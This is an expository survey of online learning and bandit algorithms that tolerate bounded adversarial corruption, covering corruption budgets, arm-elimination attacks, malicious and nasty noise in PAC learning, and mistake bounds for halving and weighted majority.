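# Online learning and bandit algorithms that withstand a bounded amount of adversarial corruption

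## Regret, bandits and the corruption budget

Online learning is the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm makes a decision, observes a result, and decides again, over many rounds. Classical "batch" learning trains once on a fixed sample, and its guarantees hold only if new data come from the same source as that sample. An online learner keeps adjusting as data arrive, so researchers can prove guarantees that hold even when an opponent picks the data. Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of spam filtering, where nobody can assume that new spam comes from the same distribution as old spam.

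Much real data is mostly honest but partly manipulated. For example, most clicks on an advertisement come from people, but a few come from bots. Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018) proposed a model of such data in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*. In their model, the feedback is honest except where an adversary changes it, and a corruption budget limits the total change over all rounds. Researchers look for algorithms whose losses grow slowly with the budget, and for lower bounds, which prove that no algorithm could lose much less.

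### What the learner gets to see

The harm a false report does depends on what else the learner sees. With labelled examples, the learner receives an item in each round, predicts its label, and then sees the correct label. The item might be an email, described by the words in it. The score is the number of wrong predictions, and a mistake bound limits that number for any sequence of items. Corruption here means a false label or a false description of the item.

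In prediction with expert advice, the learner chooses one of K actions in each round and then sees how all of them did. Dani and Hayes (2006), in *How to Beat the Adaptive Multi-Armed Bandit*, call this full information. The term "expert advice" comes from the case where the actions are forecasters and the learner decides whom to follow. Seldin's example is the stock market, where an investor who put all her money in one stock can still look up the prices of the others the next day and work out how any other choice would have done.

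In a bandit problem, the learner sees only the reward of the action it chooses. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) traces the name to a gambler facing several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look identical but pay differently, which is why the actions are called "arms". The original application was the medical trial, where a doctor sees how a patient fares on one treatment but not how the same patient would have fared on another. Similarly, a news site that picks a headline for each visitor sees only whether the visitor clicks on that headline. Some problems also reveal something about the actions not chosen. For example, a shop that sells a song at one price knows that the customer would also have bought it at any lower price.

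Bandit feedback covers only the arms the learner plays, so the learner must explore by spending some rounds on arms that look worse. This limit also makes corruption more harmful than in the expert setting, where the learner observes every expert's loss in each round, so later true losses can offset a false one. A bandit learner that receives a false reward may stop playing the arm and never collect the data that would correct the error.

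### Regret, pseudo-regret and the gap

A learner that begins in ignorance has to lose something, and regret measures how much. It is the reward of the best fixed action over all rounds minus the reward that the learner collected. Write r_t(i) for the reward of action i in round t, i_t for the learner's choice in that round, and T for the number of rounds. Then

R_T = max_i Σ_t r_t(i) − Σ_t r_t(i_t).

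Regret compares the learner with a single action held throughout because, as Dani and Hayes note, matching an arbitrary sequence of decisions chosen in hindsight is hopeless. If regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Some papers count losses instead of rewards, which only reverses the signs.

In the basic bandit problem, the stochastic one, each arm i has a fixed reward distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, with a mean μ_i that the learner does not know, and each pull draws a fresh reward. The gap Δ_i is the highest mean minus μ_i, which is the expected reward lost by pulling arm i once instead of the best arm. Pseudo-regret is the highest expected total reward of any single action minus the learner's expected total reward. For stochastic arms, it equals the sum over arms of the gap times the expected number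 of pulls.

Expected regret can be much larger than pseudo-regret. Suppose that both arms are fair coins and that the learner plays the first one for a million rounds. Its pseudo-regret is zero because neither arm is better. Its expected regret is about 280 because, about half the time, the other coin happens to come up heads more often. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, prefer pseudo-regret for stochastic arms because such luck generally keeps expected regret at the order of √T or above, whereas a good algorithm can hold pseudo-regret to the order of log T.

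Pseudo-regret is the weaker notion because it never exceeds expected regret, as Auer and Chiang (2016) note in *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits*. They add that in adversarial problems a bound on pseudo-regret carries over to expected regret only when the opponent picks the rewards independently of the player's choices. Lykouris and colleagues point out that an algorithm can have small pseudo-regret because runs with large losses cancel against runs with large gains. They therefore prove bounds that hold with high probability in each run. The distinction matters less for stochastic arms with corruption. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, show that a high-probability bound on pseudo-regret implies a similar bound on regret, up to a logarithmic factor.

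### Active arm elimination, and a cheap way to break it

One of the simplest good algorithms for stochastic arms is active arm elimination, which Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour published in 2006. It plays the arms in turn and keeps the average reward of each. Around each average it draws a confidence interval, a range that very probably contains the true mean. After n pulls of an arm, a suitable half-width for the interval is

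w(n) = √(ln(2KT/δ)/n),

where δ is the probability of failure that the user will tolerate. With this choice, all the intervals of all K arms contain the true means in all T rounds at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. As soon as the average of one arm exceeds the average of another by more than the two half-widths together, the algorithm drops the worse-looking arm and never plays it again.

If the confidence intervals are right, the algorithm never eliminates the best arm, since another arm could lead it by more than 2w(n) only if one of the intervals were wrong. For a worse arm with gap Δ, the measured difference from the best arm may understate Δ by up to 2w(n), and the algorithm eliminates the arm once that difference exceeds 2w(n). The arm is therefore eliminated at the latest when w(n) falls below Δ/4, which takes about 16 ln(2KT/δ)/Δ² pulls. Each pull adds Δ to the pseudo-regret,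 so the arm contributes at most about 16 ln(2KT/δ)/Δ, which grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

Take two arms with means 0.9 and 0.5, a million rounds and δ = 0.01. The logarithm is then ln(4 × 10⁸), or about 19.8. If the measured averages sit near the true means, the algorithm drops the worse arm after 496 pulls and has lost about 198 in all. (The worst case that the analysis allows is 1,981 pulls and a loss of 792.)

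Suppose an adversary reports the better arm's reward as 0 whenever the algorithm plays it. The observed averages are then 0 for the better arm and 0.5 for the worse one. The algorithm drops the better arm once 0.5 exceeds 2√(19.8/n), which happens after 317 pulls of each arm. By then the adversary has changed 317 rewards by 0.9 on average, about 285 units in total, and needs to change no more. The algorithm plays the worse arm for the remaining 999,366 rounds and ends with a regret of about 399,900. If the adversary also reported the worse arm's reward as 1, it would need only 80 pulls of each arm and about 112 units of corruption.

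The corruption needed for the attack also grows much more slowly than the regret it causes as the horizon increases. With a billion rounds instead of a million, zeroing the better arm's rewards takes 428 pulls and about 385 units of corruption, a third more than before, while the regret is a thousand times larger. Lykouris and colleagues point out that corrupting the first O(log T) rounds is enough. They say the same is true of the other classic method, the upper-confidence-bound algorithm, which always plays the arm whose interval reaches highest, because both algorithms base most of their decisions on a few early observations. The algorithms are also deterministic, so the adversary knows which arm comes next and can corrupt only the rewards it needs to.

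Some algorithms withstand this trick, including Exp3, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire introduced for bandits with fully adversarial rewards. Exp3 gives every arm some probability of being played in each round, and its regret is at most of order √(KT log K) whatever the rewards are. For two arms and a million rounds, that is roughly 1,200 ignoring constants, several times the 198 that arm elimination loses on uncorrupted data, and the ratio worsens as T grows. The goal is an algorithm with logarithmic loss on uncorrupted data and a modest extra loss when the data are slightly corrupted. Modified versions of arm elimination pursue this by widening the confidence intervals, subsampling the rounds, or occasionally returning to rejected arms.

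### The model and its motives

In the model of Lykouris and colleagues each round runs as follows.

1. The learner settles on a probability for each arm.
2. The environment draws an honest reward for every arm from that arm's distribution.
3. The adversary, who sees these rewards, the learner's probabilities and everything that happened in earlier rounds, replaces them with rewards of its own choosing between 0 and 1.
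4. The learner draws an arm from its probabilities and sees the replaced reward of that arm.

The reward originally drawn is the clean reward, and the adversary's replacement is the corrupted reward. The corruption in a round is the largest change the adversary makes to any arm's reward in that round, and the budget limits the sum of these maximums over all rounds.

Click fraud was the main motive for early work on corrupted bandits. A platform that earns money per click has to learn which advertisements people click on, which would be an ordinary stochastic bandit problem if there were no bots. A bot can repeatedly run searches that trigger a certain advertisement and never click on it, so that the advertisement looks unpopular and a competitor's takes its place. Rivals can similarly mislead recommendation services by writing fake reviews. Corruption need not be malicious. Building work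 next door can make a restaurant disappointing for a month, and a model that allows for a worst-case adversary covers that too. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) still cites click fraud, fake ratings and users who poison the feedback as motives.

"Best of both worlds" algorithms, which achieve logarithmic regret on stochastic rewards and regret of order √T on adversarial ones, existed before 2018. According to Lykouris and colleagues, the analysis of those algorithms did not extend to almost stochastic data. The corruption budget was meant to cover the cases between these extremes.

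### What a corruption model has to specify

A regret bound with a term C can mean different things in different papers, depending on what the corruption budget counts, when the adversary moves, whether the learner knows the budget, and which rewards count towards regret.

Lykouris and colleagues measure corruption by C∞, the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm. Another measure, C, sums only the changes to the arms the learner played. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) compare the two in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*. C is at most C∞, because the change to the played arm cannot exceed the largest change to any arm. A cruder measure is k, the number of corrupted rounds. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, each corrupted round adds at most 1 to C∞, so C∞ is at most k. Gupta and colleagues begin their paper with k and then switch to C∞.

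Liu and colleagues also list measures used in earlier work on linear bandits, where an arm's mean reward is a linear function of its features. One is T times the largest single change. Another is √(T Σ_t c_t²), where c_t is the change to the played arm in round t. These suit a model that is slightly wrong in every round, but they give very large values for a short burst of corruption. The two-arm attack above corrupts 317 rounds and measures about 285 under both C and C∞, about 16,000 under the squared measure, and 900,000 under the largest-change measure. A regret bound proportional to the largest-change measure would be nearly worthless against such an attack, though it might be the best available for a model with a small permanent error.

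The choice of timing has the largest consequences. A weak adversary fixes the corruption of every arm before the learner's action is drawn, while a strong adversary chooses it after seeing the action. If the learner plays an arm with probability 0.01, a weak adversary must corrupt that arm in about a hundred rounds to falsify one observation, and all of that corruption counts against its budget. A strong adversary can wait until the learner plays the arm and corrupt only that round, a strategy Di and Gu describe. This strategy is especially damaging to algorithms such as Exp3, which divide each observed reward by the arm's probability to compensate for observing it rarely, because one unit of corruption then shifts the estimate by a hundred.

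*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference between strong and weak adversaries with an attack that lowers the best arm's reward below the runner-up's whenever the learner plays the best arm. If the learner then plays that arm rarely, a strong adversary's total corruption may be only logarithmic in T, whereas a weak adversary cannot tell when the arm will be played and has to corrupt it in all T rounds.

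Liu and colleagues show that distinguishing strong and weak adversaries by when they act is equivalent to distinguishing them by how their corruption is counted. A strong adversary can plan its corruption in advance for each arm the learner might play, then carry out the part that applies. We can therefore let every adversary commit before the draw, and count only the corruption of the played arm for the strong one (C) and the largest entry in the plan for the weak one (C∞). Randomness matters because an adversary can predict a deterministic learner's arm and plan no corruption for the others, which makes C∞ equal to C and the weak adversary as dangerous as the strong one. In the two-arm attack, if the learner had tossed a coin for its arm in each round instead of alternating, a weak adversary would have had to corrupt the better arm in every round until elimination, using about 570 units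 of corruption instead of 285.

Some algorithms take an upper bound on the corruption budget as an input. They can then allow for the worst corruption within that bound, but Lykouris and colleagues point out that the simplest version of their algorithm incurs the extra regret even when there is no corruption. A corruption-agnostic algorithm isn't given a bound, and its regret guarantee depends on the actual corruption. Gupta and colleagues treat this as a random quantity, since the amount an adaptive adversary corrupts depends on how the run goes. Agnostic guarantees are more useful in settings such as advertising, where a platform does not know next month's fraud, but they are harder to obtain, especially against strong adversaries.

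The last choice is whether to score the learner on clean or corrupted rewards. Lykouris and colleagues use corrupted rewards in their main results. Gupta and colleagues use the clean means, arguing that nobody cares about the false rewards in click fraud and fake reviews. They also consider a version that counts only the rounds the adversary did not corrupt. Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, sensibly recommends corrupted losses when the corruption changes what really happens, as when an expert's forecast is itself corrupted and the learner acts on it, and clean losses when it changes only what the learner observes.

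The two scores differ by at most 2C∞, because in each round the corruption can shift the learner's reward and the comparison arm's reward, each by no more than that round's largest change. In the two-arm attack the scores are equal, since the corruption removes the same 285 units from the learner's total and the better arm's total. The difference matters when the budget is large compared with the regret. Ito proves a regret bound on corrupted losses that depends on the budget only through its square root, but converting it to clean losses adds a term of order C∞, which is then much larger than the square-root term.

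| Paper | What the budget counts | When the adversary moves | Does the learner know the budget? | Rewards that count towards regret | The paper's name for the adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | C∞ | before the draw | no; one variant does | corrupted; also covers clean | adaptive |
| Gupta and colleagues | C∞ | before the draw | no | clean; also covers corrupted | adaptive |
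| Ito | C∞, on expected losses | before the draw | no | corrupted | oblivious |
| Liu and colleagues | C∞ and C | either | yes, in the main results | clean | weak and strong |
| Wang and colleagues | C | after the draw | both cases | clean | strong |
| Di and Gu | C | after the draw | yes | clean | strong |

Papers use the names in the last column differently. Wang and colleagues call the adversary who moves before the draw "medium" and reserve "weak" for one who ignores the learner's behaviour. They also call the medium adversary's changes "corruption" and the strong one's "attack". Ito, who cites a 2020 paper by Hajiesmaili and colleagues for the distinction, calls the table's weak adversary "oblivious" and its strong one "targeted". Ito's oblivious adversary reacts to the learner's current probabilities, but in the older bandit literature, and in Auer and Chiang's usage, an oblivious opponent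 picks the rewards without regard to the player's choices. It is safest to check the order of moves in each paper's protocol.

### Why the budget has to be sublinear

No algorithm can guarantee clean regret below the order of the budget. Gupta and colleagues prove this with two arms whose rewards are always 1 and 0. In each of the first 2C∞ rounds, the adversary tosses a fair coin and swaps the two rewards if it comes up heads. Both arms then look like fair coins, so the learner cannot tell them apart. Averaged over the two possible positions of the good arm, the learner picks the bad one half the time, so its expected clean regret over these rounds is C∞. The adversary also uses C∞ of its budget on average, since it swaps in half the rounds and each swap uses 1. The bound holds even if the learner knows the budget or sees the rewards of both arms after each round.

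So if the budget is a fixed fraction of T, even one per cent, clean regret is at least a fixed fraction of T as well, and the learner never closes in on the best arm. Sublinear regret therefore requires a sublinear budget. A sublinear budget is not enough without a suitable algorithm, as the example of arm elimination with 285 units of corruption in a million rounds shows.

This is consistent with Exp3's regret staying near √T at any level of corruption, because Exp3's bound applies to the corrupted rewards it sees. If the adversary runs its coin-tossing for a million rounds, about half of them have no swap. On those rounds the good arm gives a reward of 1 and the learner averages 0.5, so the learner falls behind by about 250,000. On the swapped rounds the good arm gives 0 and the learner still averages 0.5, so it gains back about 250,000. Corrupted regret is therefore close to zero, while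 clean regret is about half a million. Clean regret is the more relevant measure for an advertiser who wants real customers.

The requirement also separates the budget model from older models in which corruption occurs at a constant rate. Gupta and colleagues consider an adversary who may corrupt each round independently with probability η. They find a regret of about ηT plus the usual logarithmic term, so the learner continues to fall short of the best arm by roughly η per round. *CRIMED* (2023) also removes the limit on the size of each corruption, so randomly chosen rewards may change by any amount. No finite budget describes that setting, and the methods for it draw more on robust statistics than on tracking total corruption.

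## Malicious examples at a fixed rate in batch learning

Researchers studied corruption at a constant rate more than thirty years before Lykouris and colleagues proposed the corruption budget. They began with batch learning, in which the learner receives one sample, part of which an adversary has falsified, and returns a rule for classifying new items. This setting has no rounds and does not measure regret.

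### Probably approximately correct learning

Valiant defined the standard model of batch learning in 1984. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, illustrates it with a child who looks at pictures while an adult says which ones show a dog. An unknown distribution produces the items, and an unknown rule, the target, labels them. The learner knows only that the target belongs to a certain class of rules, for example all rules that mark an email as spam if it contains certain words and lacks certain others. The learner uses n labelled examples to produce a hypothesis, whose error is the probability that it mislabels a new item from the same distribution.

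An algorithm is a probably approximately correct (PAC) learner for the class if, for every distribution and target, its hypothesis has error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The definition allows error ε because the learner may never see some rare items, and failure probability δ because its sample may be unrepresentative. Richer classes need more examples, and richness is usually measured by the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of items that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Without noise, about d/ε examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

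### The limit on malicious noise

Valiant introduced malicious noise in 1985. At noise rate η, each example is honest with probability 1 − η, and otherwise an adversary chooses both the item and its label. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, assume that the adversary knows the target, the distribution and the learner's internal state, and has unlimited computing power. The learner must still be accurate on honest items, a criterion that corresponds to clean regret in the bandit setting.

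Valiant suspected that learning under such noise was possible only at very low rates. Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the noise rate reaches ε/(1 + ε). In their proof, the learner has separate sources of positive and negative examples, and the argument uses four items. With a single source, two items are enough.

Let item a have probability 1 − ε and item b have probability ε. Two rules in the class agree on a, but the first labels b positive and the second labels it negative. If the first rule is the target, the learner sees b with a positive label with probability (1 − η)ε, and the adversary uses each of its turns to insert b with a negative label, which happens with probability η. If the second rule is the target, the adversary inserts b with a positive label instead. The learner sees exactly the same mixture in both cases when

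η = (1 − η)ε, that is, η = ε/(1 + ε).

More data cannot help, because the two situations produce identical data. Whichever label the hypothesis gives to b, it has error ε under one of the two targets. At higher noise rates, the adversary can give honest examples on some of its turns to lower the effective rate to the same value. Gupta and colleagues' lower bound for two arms uses the same argument, with swapped rewards instead of swapped labels.

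Solving for ε gives an error floor of η/(1 − η). At η = 0.05 the floor is 0.053. A learner can therefore be 90 per cent accurate only if the noise rate is below 9.1 per cent.

Random errors are much easier to handle. If chance flips each label with probability η below one half, the correct label is still the more common one for every item, and Kearns and Li cite polynomial-time algorithms by Angluin and Laird that tolerate any constant rate in this range. The malicious adversary does more damage with a smaller share of the examples because it can concentrate them all on items where two plausible rules disagree.

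### Why minimizing training error comes close to the floor

The obvious method is empirical risk minimization, which picks the rule in the class that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample. If the adversary supplied ηn of the n examples, the target is wrong on at most those ηn, so the chosen rule also makes at most ηn mistakes. Even if all of them fall on the (1 − η)n honest examples, the rule mislabels at most a fraction η/(1 − η) of those examples. Because the honest examples are drawn from the true distribution, with enough of them the rule's true error is at most slightly above η/(1 − η), which matches the lower bound.

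Approximately minimizing disagreements with the sample is enough when the noise rate η is well below the limit. Kearns and Li show that when η is below ε/4, any hypothesis that agrees with at least a fraction 1 − ε/2 of a large enough sample has error below ε with high probability.

The method needs many examples when the noise rate is close to the limit. Let ρ = ε/(1 + ε) − η be the distance between the limit and the actual noise rate. In the two-item example, the true label of b leads the false one by an average of (1 − η)ε − η per example, or (1 + ε)ρ. After n examples the lead is about nρ, but b has appeared about 2εn times, so chance alone can shift the lead by about √(2εn). The lead is clearly larger than this random variation only when n is well above ε/ρ².

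Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, in *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (1999), proved that every learner needs at least on the order of ε/ρ² + d/ρ examples, up to logarithmic factors. According to an earlier conference version, *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, empirical risk minimization needs at least about dε/ρ² examples when the noise is near the limit. The conference version also reports that at least one class of each VC dimension has an algorithm that matches the general lower bound. With ε = 0.1, η = 0.09 and d = 100, ρ is about 0.0009. Ignoring constants, the general lower bound is then about 230,000 examples, and the bound for empirical risk minimization is about 12 million.

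### Halving the floor by tossing a coin

The two-item proof assumes that the hypothesis commits to one label for b. A predictor that tosses a fair coin whenever it meets b has error ε/2 under both targets. The adversary's advantage was that the target could be whichever rule the learner had not picked, and a coin toss leaves nothing to exploit. (Kearns and Li remark that their results also hold for hypotheses that toss coins, but this example shows that their limit does not.)

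Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that no randomized predictor can guarantee an error below ½·η/(1 − η), half the old lower bound of η/(1 − η). They reached that value only with samples larger than the whole set of possible items, and with a sample proportional to d they reached 6/7 of the old bound. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, gave an algorithm that comes within ε of ½·η/(1 − η) using O(d/ε²) examples. At η = 0.05, the lower bound falls from 0.053 to 0.026.

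Blanc's algorithm looks for a randomized predictor such that, for every rule c in the class, the expected number of mistakes on the examples c labels correctly is at most half the number of examples c labels wrongly. The learner doesn't know which rule is the target, but the condition covers it too. The target is wrong on at most ηn examples, so the predictor makes at most ηn/2 expected mistakes on the honest ones. Dividing by (1 − η)n gives an expected error rate of at most ½·η/(1 − η) on the honest examples.

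To show that one predictor can satisfy all these conditions together, Blanc writes each condition as a loss that is linear in the predictor and applies the minimax theorem from game theory. It is then enough to find, for each probability distribution over rules, a predictor that meets the condition on average over that distribution. A weighted vote with the majority exaggerated does this. If the votes on an item split evenly, the predictor tosses a fair coin. If three quarters of the weight is on "positive", the predictor must answer "positive" with probability at least 5/6.

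With probability 16/19, the predictor draws seven rules from the distribution and follows their majority vote. Otherwise it follows a single drawn rule. Seven is the smallest number of rules whose majority exaggerates close votes enough, and these majorities are still simple enough for a sample of order d/ε² to be representative. To find the distribution, the algorithm starts with any rule, then repeatedly finds the rule whose condition the current predictor violates most and shifts some weight to it. This takes O(1/ε) rounds, each with one call to an empirical risk minimization procedure.

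The improvement is an average over the coin tosses, so the predictor is still wrong half the time on the disputed items. Blanc also shows that if no single item has a large probability, making the tosses once in advance gives a deterministic rule with about the same error. The earlier lower bound on error therefore applies only when the same item appears repeatedly.

### Nasty noise

Under malicious noise, the examples the adversary may replace are chosen at random. In 2002, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced a stronger model called nasty noise, in which the adversary sees the whole honest sample before choosing which examples to replace. The number it may replace has the same distribution as under malicious noise. As in the step from a weak to a strong bandit adversary, the adversary has more information when it decides.

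Nasty noise doubles the error floor for deterministic hypotheses to about 2η. If two rules disagree on a region of probability 2η, the adversary can flip half the labels there so that the region looks the same under either rule. This takes only a fraction η of the sample because each flip removes a true label as well as adding a false one, whereas a malicious adversary can only add false ones. Empirical risk minimization again reaches the floor. It makes at most ηn mistakes on the sample it sees, and at worst also misclassifies the ηn honest examples that the adversary removed.

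Predicting by coin toss on the disputed region reduces the error to η, which is optimal if the adversary can change only labels. An adversary who can also change the items can force an error of 3η/2 if the learner does not know the distribution, and this is the best possible error in that setting. In Blanc's construction, one item has probability η. The adversary replaces most of its appearances, so that it looks like one of many rare items, and gives the few that remain the wrong label. The adversary uses the replacements to make the labels of a second item, also of probability about η, look like coin tosses. The learner's error is then η on the first item and η/2 on the second. A learner that knows the distribution notices that a common item has become rare, and can reduce its error to η.

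| Adversary, at η = 0.05 | Lowest error, deterministic | Lowest error, randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| Nasty, distribution unknown | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| Nasty, distribution known | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| Nasty, labels only | 0.100 | 0.050 |

### What tolerance costs in computing time

These floors do not account for running time. Finding the rule with the fewest mistakes can require searching the whole class. Kearns and Li show this difficulty for rules of the form "contains these words and lacks those". Finding an efficient algorithm that outputs such a rule and tolerates close to the optimal noise rate is at least as hard as improving the best known approximation for set cover, a hard problem in combinatorial optimization.

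They also give a general method for making an efficient learner tolerate some noise. If the learner needs s honest examples, the method runs it many times on fresh samples of size s. At a noise rate of (ln s)/s, each sample has no false examples with probability at least about 1/s², so on the order of s² runs will very probably include one with a clean sample. The method then tests all the resulting hypotheses on a further sample and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements, which gives a good rule. For s = 1,000 it tolerates a noise rate of about 0.7 per cent, far below the limit for most useful values of ε.

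The gap is especially wide for halfspaces, which classify an item by the sign of a weighted sum of its features. A halfspace with d features has VC dimension d, so the general method tolerates a rate that shrinks roughly as 1/d. Shen (2021), in *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, analyses a polynomial-time algorithm by Awasthi and co-authors that tolerates a near-optimal rate in any dimension. The algorithm needs about d examples, up to logarithmic factors, whereas the best earlier analysis required d². A version of it also handles nasty noise. These guarantees assume that the honest items follow an isotropic log-concave distribution, which has a single peak, thin tails and the same spread in every direction, as the standard bell curve does.

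With unlimited computing time, malicious and nasty noise differ only by constant factors. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same holds for efficient algorithms if they must work for every distribution. Any efficient learner with error ε under malicious noise at rate η can be converted into an efficient learner with error about ε(1 − η) + η under nasty noise at the same rate. The two optimal errors for malicious noise, η/(1 − η) and half of that, become 2η and 3η/2, so the conversion loses almost nothing.

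The answer is different for a single fixed distribution. Assuming one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which much of cryptography relies), Blanc and Huang's group constructed, for any factor r, a class that an efficient algorithm can learn under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51 per cent accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. Their malicious-noise learner uses contradictions in the data. If an item appears as both positive and negative, the adversary must have supplied one of the two copies, which reveals something about its behaviour. A nasty adversary can remove the uncorrupted copy and leave no contradiction. For algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, the group proved that the tolerable rates of malicious and nasty noise differ by at most about a factor of two.

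### From a rate to a budget

With noise rate η, the adversary falsifies k ≈ ηn of the n examples, so its corruption budget grows in proportion to the sample. At five per cent, the budget is about 50,000 examples in a sample of a million and 50 million in a sample of a billion. The error therefore settles at a floor, as clean regret does when the bandit budget is a fixed fraction of T. The floor disappears if the budget is sublinear. An adversary who may falsify any k examples is equivalent to a nasty one at rate k/n, and empirical risk minimization then has error of about 2k/n plus the usual sampling error. If k is 1,000, the 2k/n term is 0.2 per cent for a million examples and 0.0002 per cent for a billion.

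An algorithm that survives a constant rate of corruption can still fail under a smaller total budget. The two-arm attack on active arm elimination corrupted only 0.03 per cent of a million rounds, but all of them were among the first 634, where the rate was one half. An adversary who may corrupt each round only with probability 0.05 corrupts about 50,000 rounds in total but only about 32 of the first 634. It can pull the better arm's average down to about 0.855 and push the worse arm's up to about 0.525, and the algorithm very probably still keeps the right arm. A batch learner is safe from such bursts because it weighs the whole sample at once. A sequential learner has to predict as the false examples arrive, and an algorithm that reads a contaminated stream in one pass cannot go back to them.

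Bounds for a corruption budget translate better to a fixed corruption rate than the reverse. If a bandit algorithm's regret is at most its corruption-free regret plus a constant times the budget, then with a budget of 0.05T its average regret per round tends to at most a constant times 0.05 as T grows. This is the same order as the floor for malicious noise. A multiplicative bound, in which the budget multiplies a regret that grows with T, exceeds T at that budget for large T and so guarantees nothing.

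## Mistake bounds when some labels or attributes are false

In 1988 Nick Littlestone proposed the mistake-bound model for learning from labelled examples one at a time, with no separate training phase. As in PAC learning, the labels come from an unknown target rule in a known class, but the examples are not drawn from a distribution, and an adversary may present them in any order. The bound on the number of mistakes must hold for sequences of any length.

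The mistake bound already covers the worst choice of items, so an adversary cannot push the number of mistakes above it by inserting extra items with correct labels. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) studies this attack for data streams. False labels are more serious because the basic bounds assume that some rule in the class fits every label.

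### Halving and the Littlestone dimension

The halving algorithm starts with a class of N rules, keeps a list of those that agree with every label so far, and predicts by majority vote. Each mistake removes at least half the rules on the list. On clean data the target rule always stays on the list, so the algorithm makes at most log₂N mistakes. For 1,000 rules, log₂N is 9.97, so it makes at most 9 mistakes.

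A bound based on the number of rules can overstate how many mistakes a learner must make. In *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, Daga and Ramu (2026) consider rules that mark either one unbroken run of points or no points as positive. On five points there are 16 such rules, so halving guarantees at most 4 mistakes, but by their formula the best learner makes at most 3.

For any class of rules, Littlestone found the smallest mistake bound that a deterministic learner can guarantee when some rule in the class fits every label. This number is now called the Littlestone dimension, L. It is defined using binary trees that have an item at each fork, with one branch for a positive label and one for a negative label. The class shatters such a tree if, for every path from the root to a leaf, some rule gives the labels on that path. L is the depth of the deepest complete tree that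 the class shatters.

An adversary can force L mistakes by walking down such a tree. It presents the item at the root, reports the label that the learner did not predict, follows the branch for that label and repeats at the next node. Some rule in the class fits all these labels because the class shatters the tree.

A learner can also guarantee at most L mistakes. Before each prediction, it splits the surviving rules into those that call the item positive and those that call it negative, and predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. The two groups cannot both have the same dimension as the whole set, because joining their trees under the new item would then give a tree deeper than that dimension allows. After a mistake, only the other group survives, so the dimension falls by at least 1.

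Some classes that are easy to learn from a batch have no finite mistake bound. Threshold rules on the numbers between 0 and 1 have VC dimension 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite, because an adversary can always ask about a number inside the range where the threshold could still lie.

### What one false label does to halving

Suppose there are 1,000 items, numbered 1 to 1,000, and rule i labels an item positive if its number is at most i. The target is rule 700. Item 501 arrives first, and the adversary reports it as negative. The halving algorithm deletes rules 501 to 1,000, including the target. The 500 surviving rules all label items 501 to 700 negative, so the next correct label on one of those items contradicts every surviving rule. If the algorithm ignores the contradiction and keeps its list, it will always misclassify those 200 items. Active arm elimination has the same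 weakness because it also permanently deletes arms based on evidence that may be false.

A simple fix is to restart with the full class whenever the list becomes empty. A list of 1,000 rules empties after at most 10 mistakes, and only if at least one label since the last restart was false. With k false labels there are at most k restarts, so the learner makes at most 10k + 9 mistakes, or 109 for k = 10. The bound is multiplicative because each false label can force a new search.

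### Weighted majority

When a rule makes a mistake, Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority algorithm cuts the rule's weight in half, whereas the halving algorithm would delete the rule. Every rule starts with weight 1, and the learner predicts the label whose supporting rules have more total weight.

Let M be the number of mistakes the learner makes and m the number that the best rule makes. When the learner errs, at least half the total weight was on the wrong side, and that part shrinks by half, so the total falls to at most three quarters of its previous value. After M mistakes the total is at most N(3/4)^M. The best rule alone still has weight (1/2)^m. Therefore

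(1/2)^m ≤ N(3/4)^M, which gives M ≤ (m + log₂N)/log₂(4/3) ≈ 2.41(m + log₂N).

For N = 1,000, the weighted algorithm makes at most 24 mistakes when m = 0 and 48 when m = 10. Halving with restarts makes at most 9 and 109. The weighted algorithm's guarantee is worse on clean data, but each extra error by the best rule adds about 2.4 mistakes to its bound, compared with about 10 for halving. If k labels are false, the target disagrees with at most k of the reported labels, so m is at most k. The bound also counts the learner's mistakes against the reported labels, and counting them against the true labels changes the total by at most k.

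The learner can also multiply the weight of a mistaken rule by some other factor β between 0 and 1. The same argument then gives

M ≤ (m log₂(1/β) + log₂N)/log₂(2/(1 + β)).

With β = 0.9, each error by the best rule adds about 2.05 to the mistake bound, but the coefficient of log₂N rises from 2.41 to 13.5. For N = 1,000 and m = 10, the bound is 155, much worse than the 48 for β = 1/2. For m = 1,000, it is 2,189, compared with 2,433 for β = 1/2. A gentle penalty therefore gives a lower bound only when there are many false labels.

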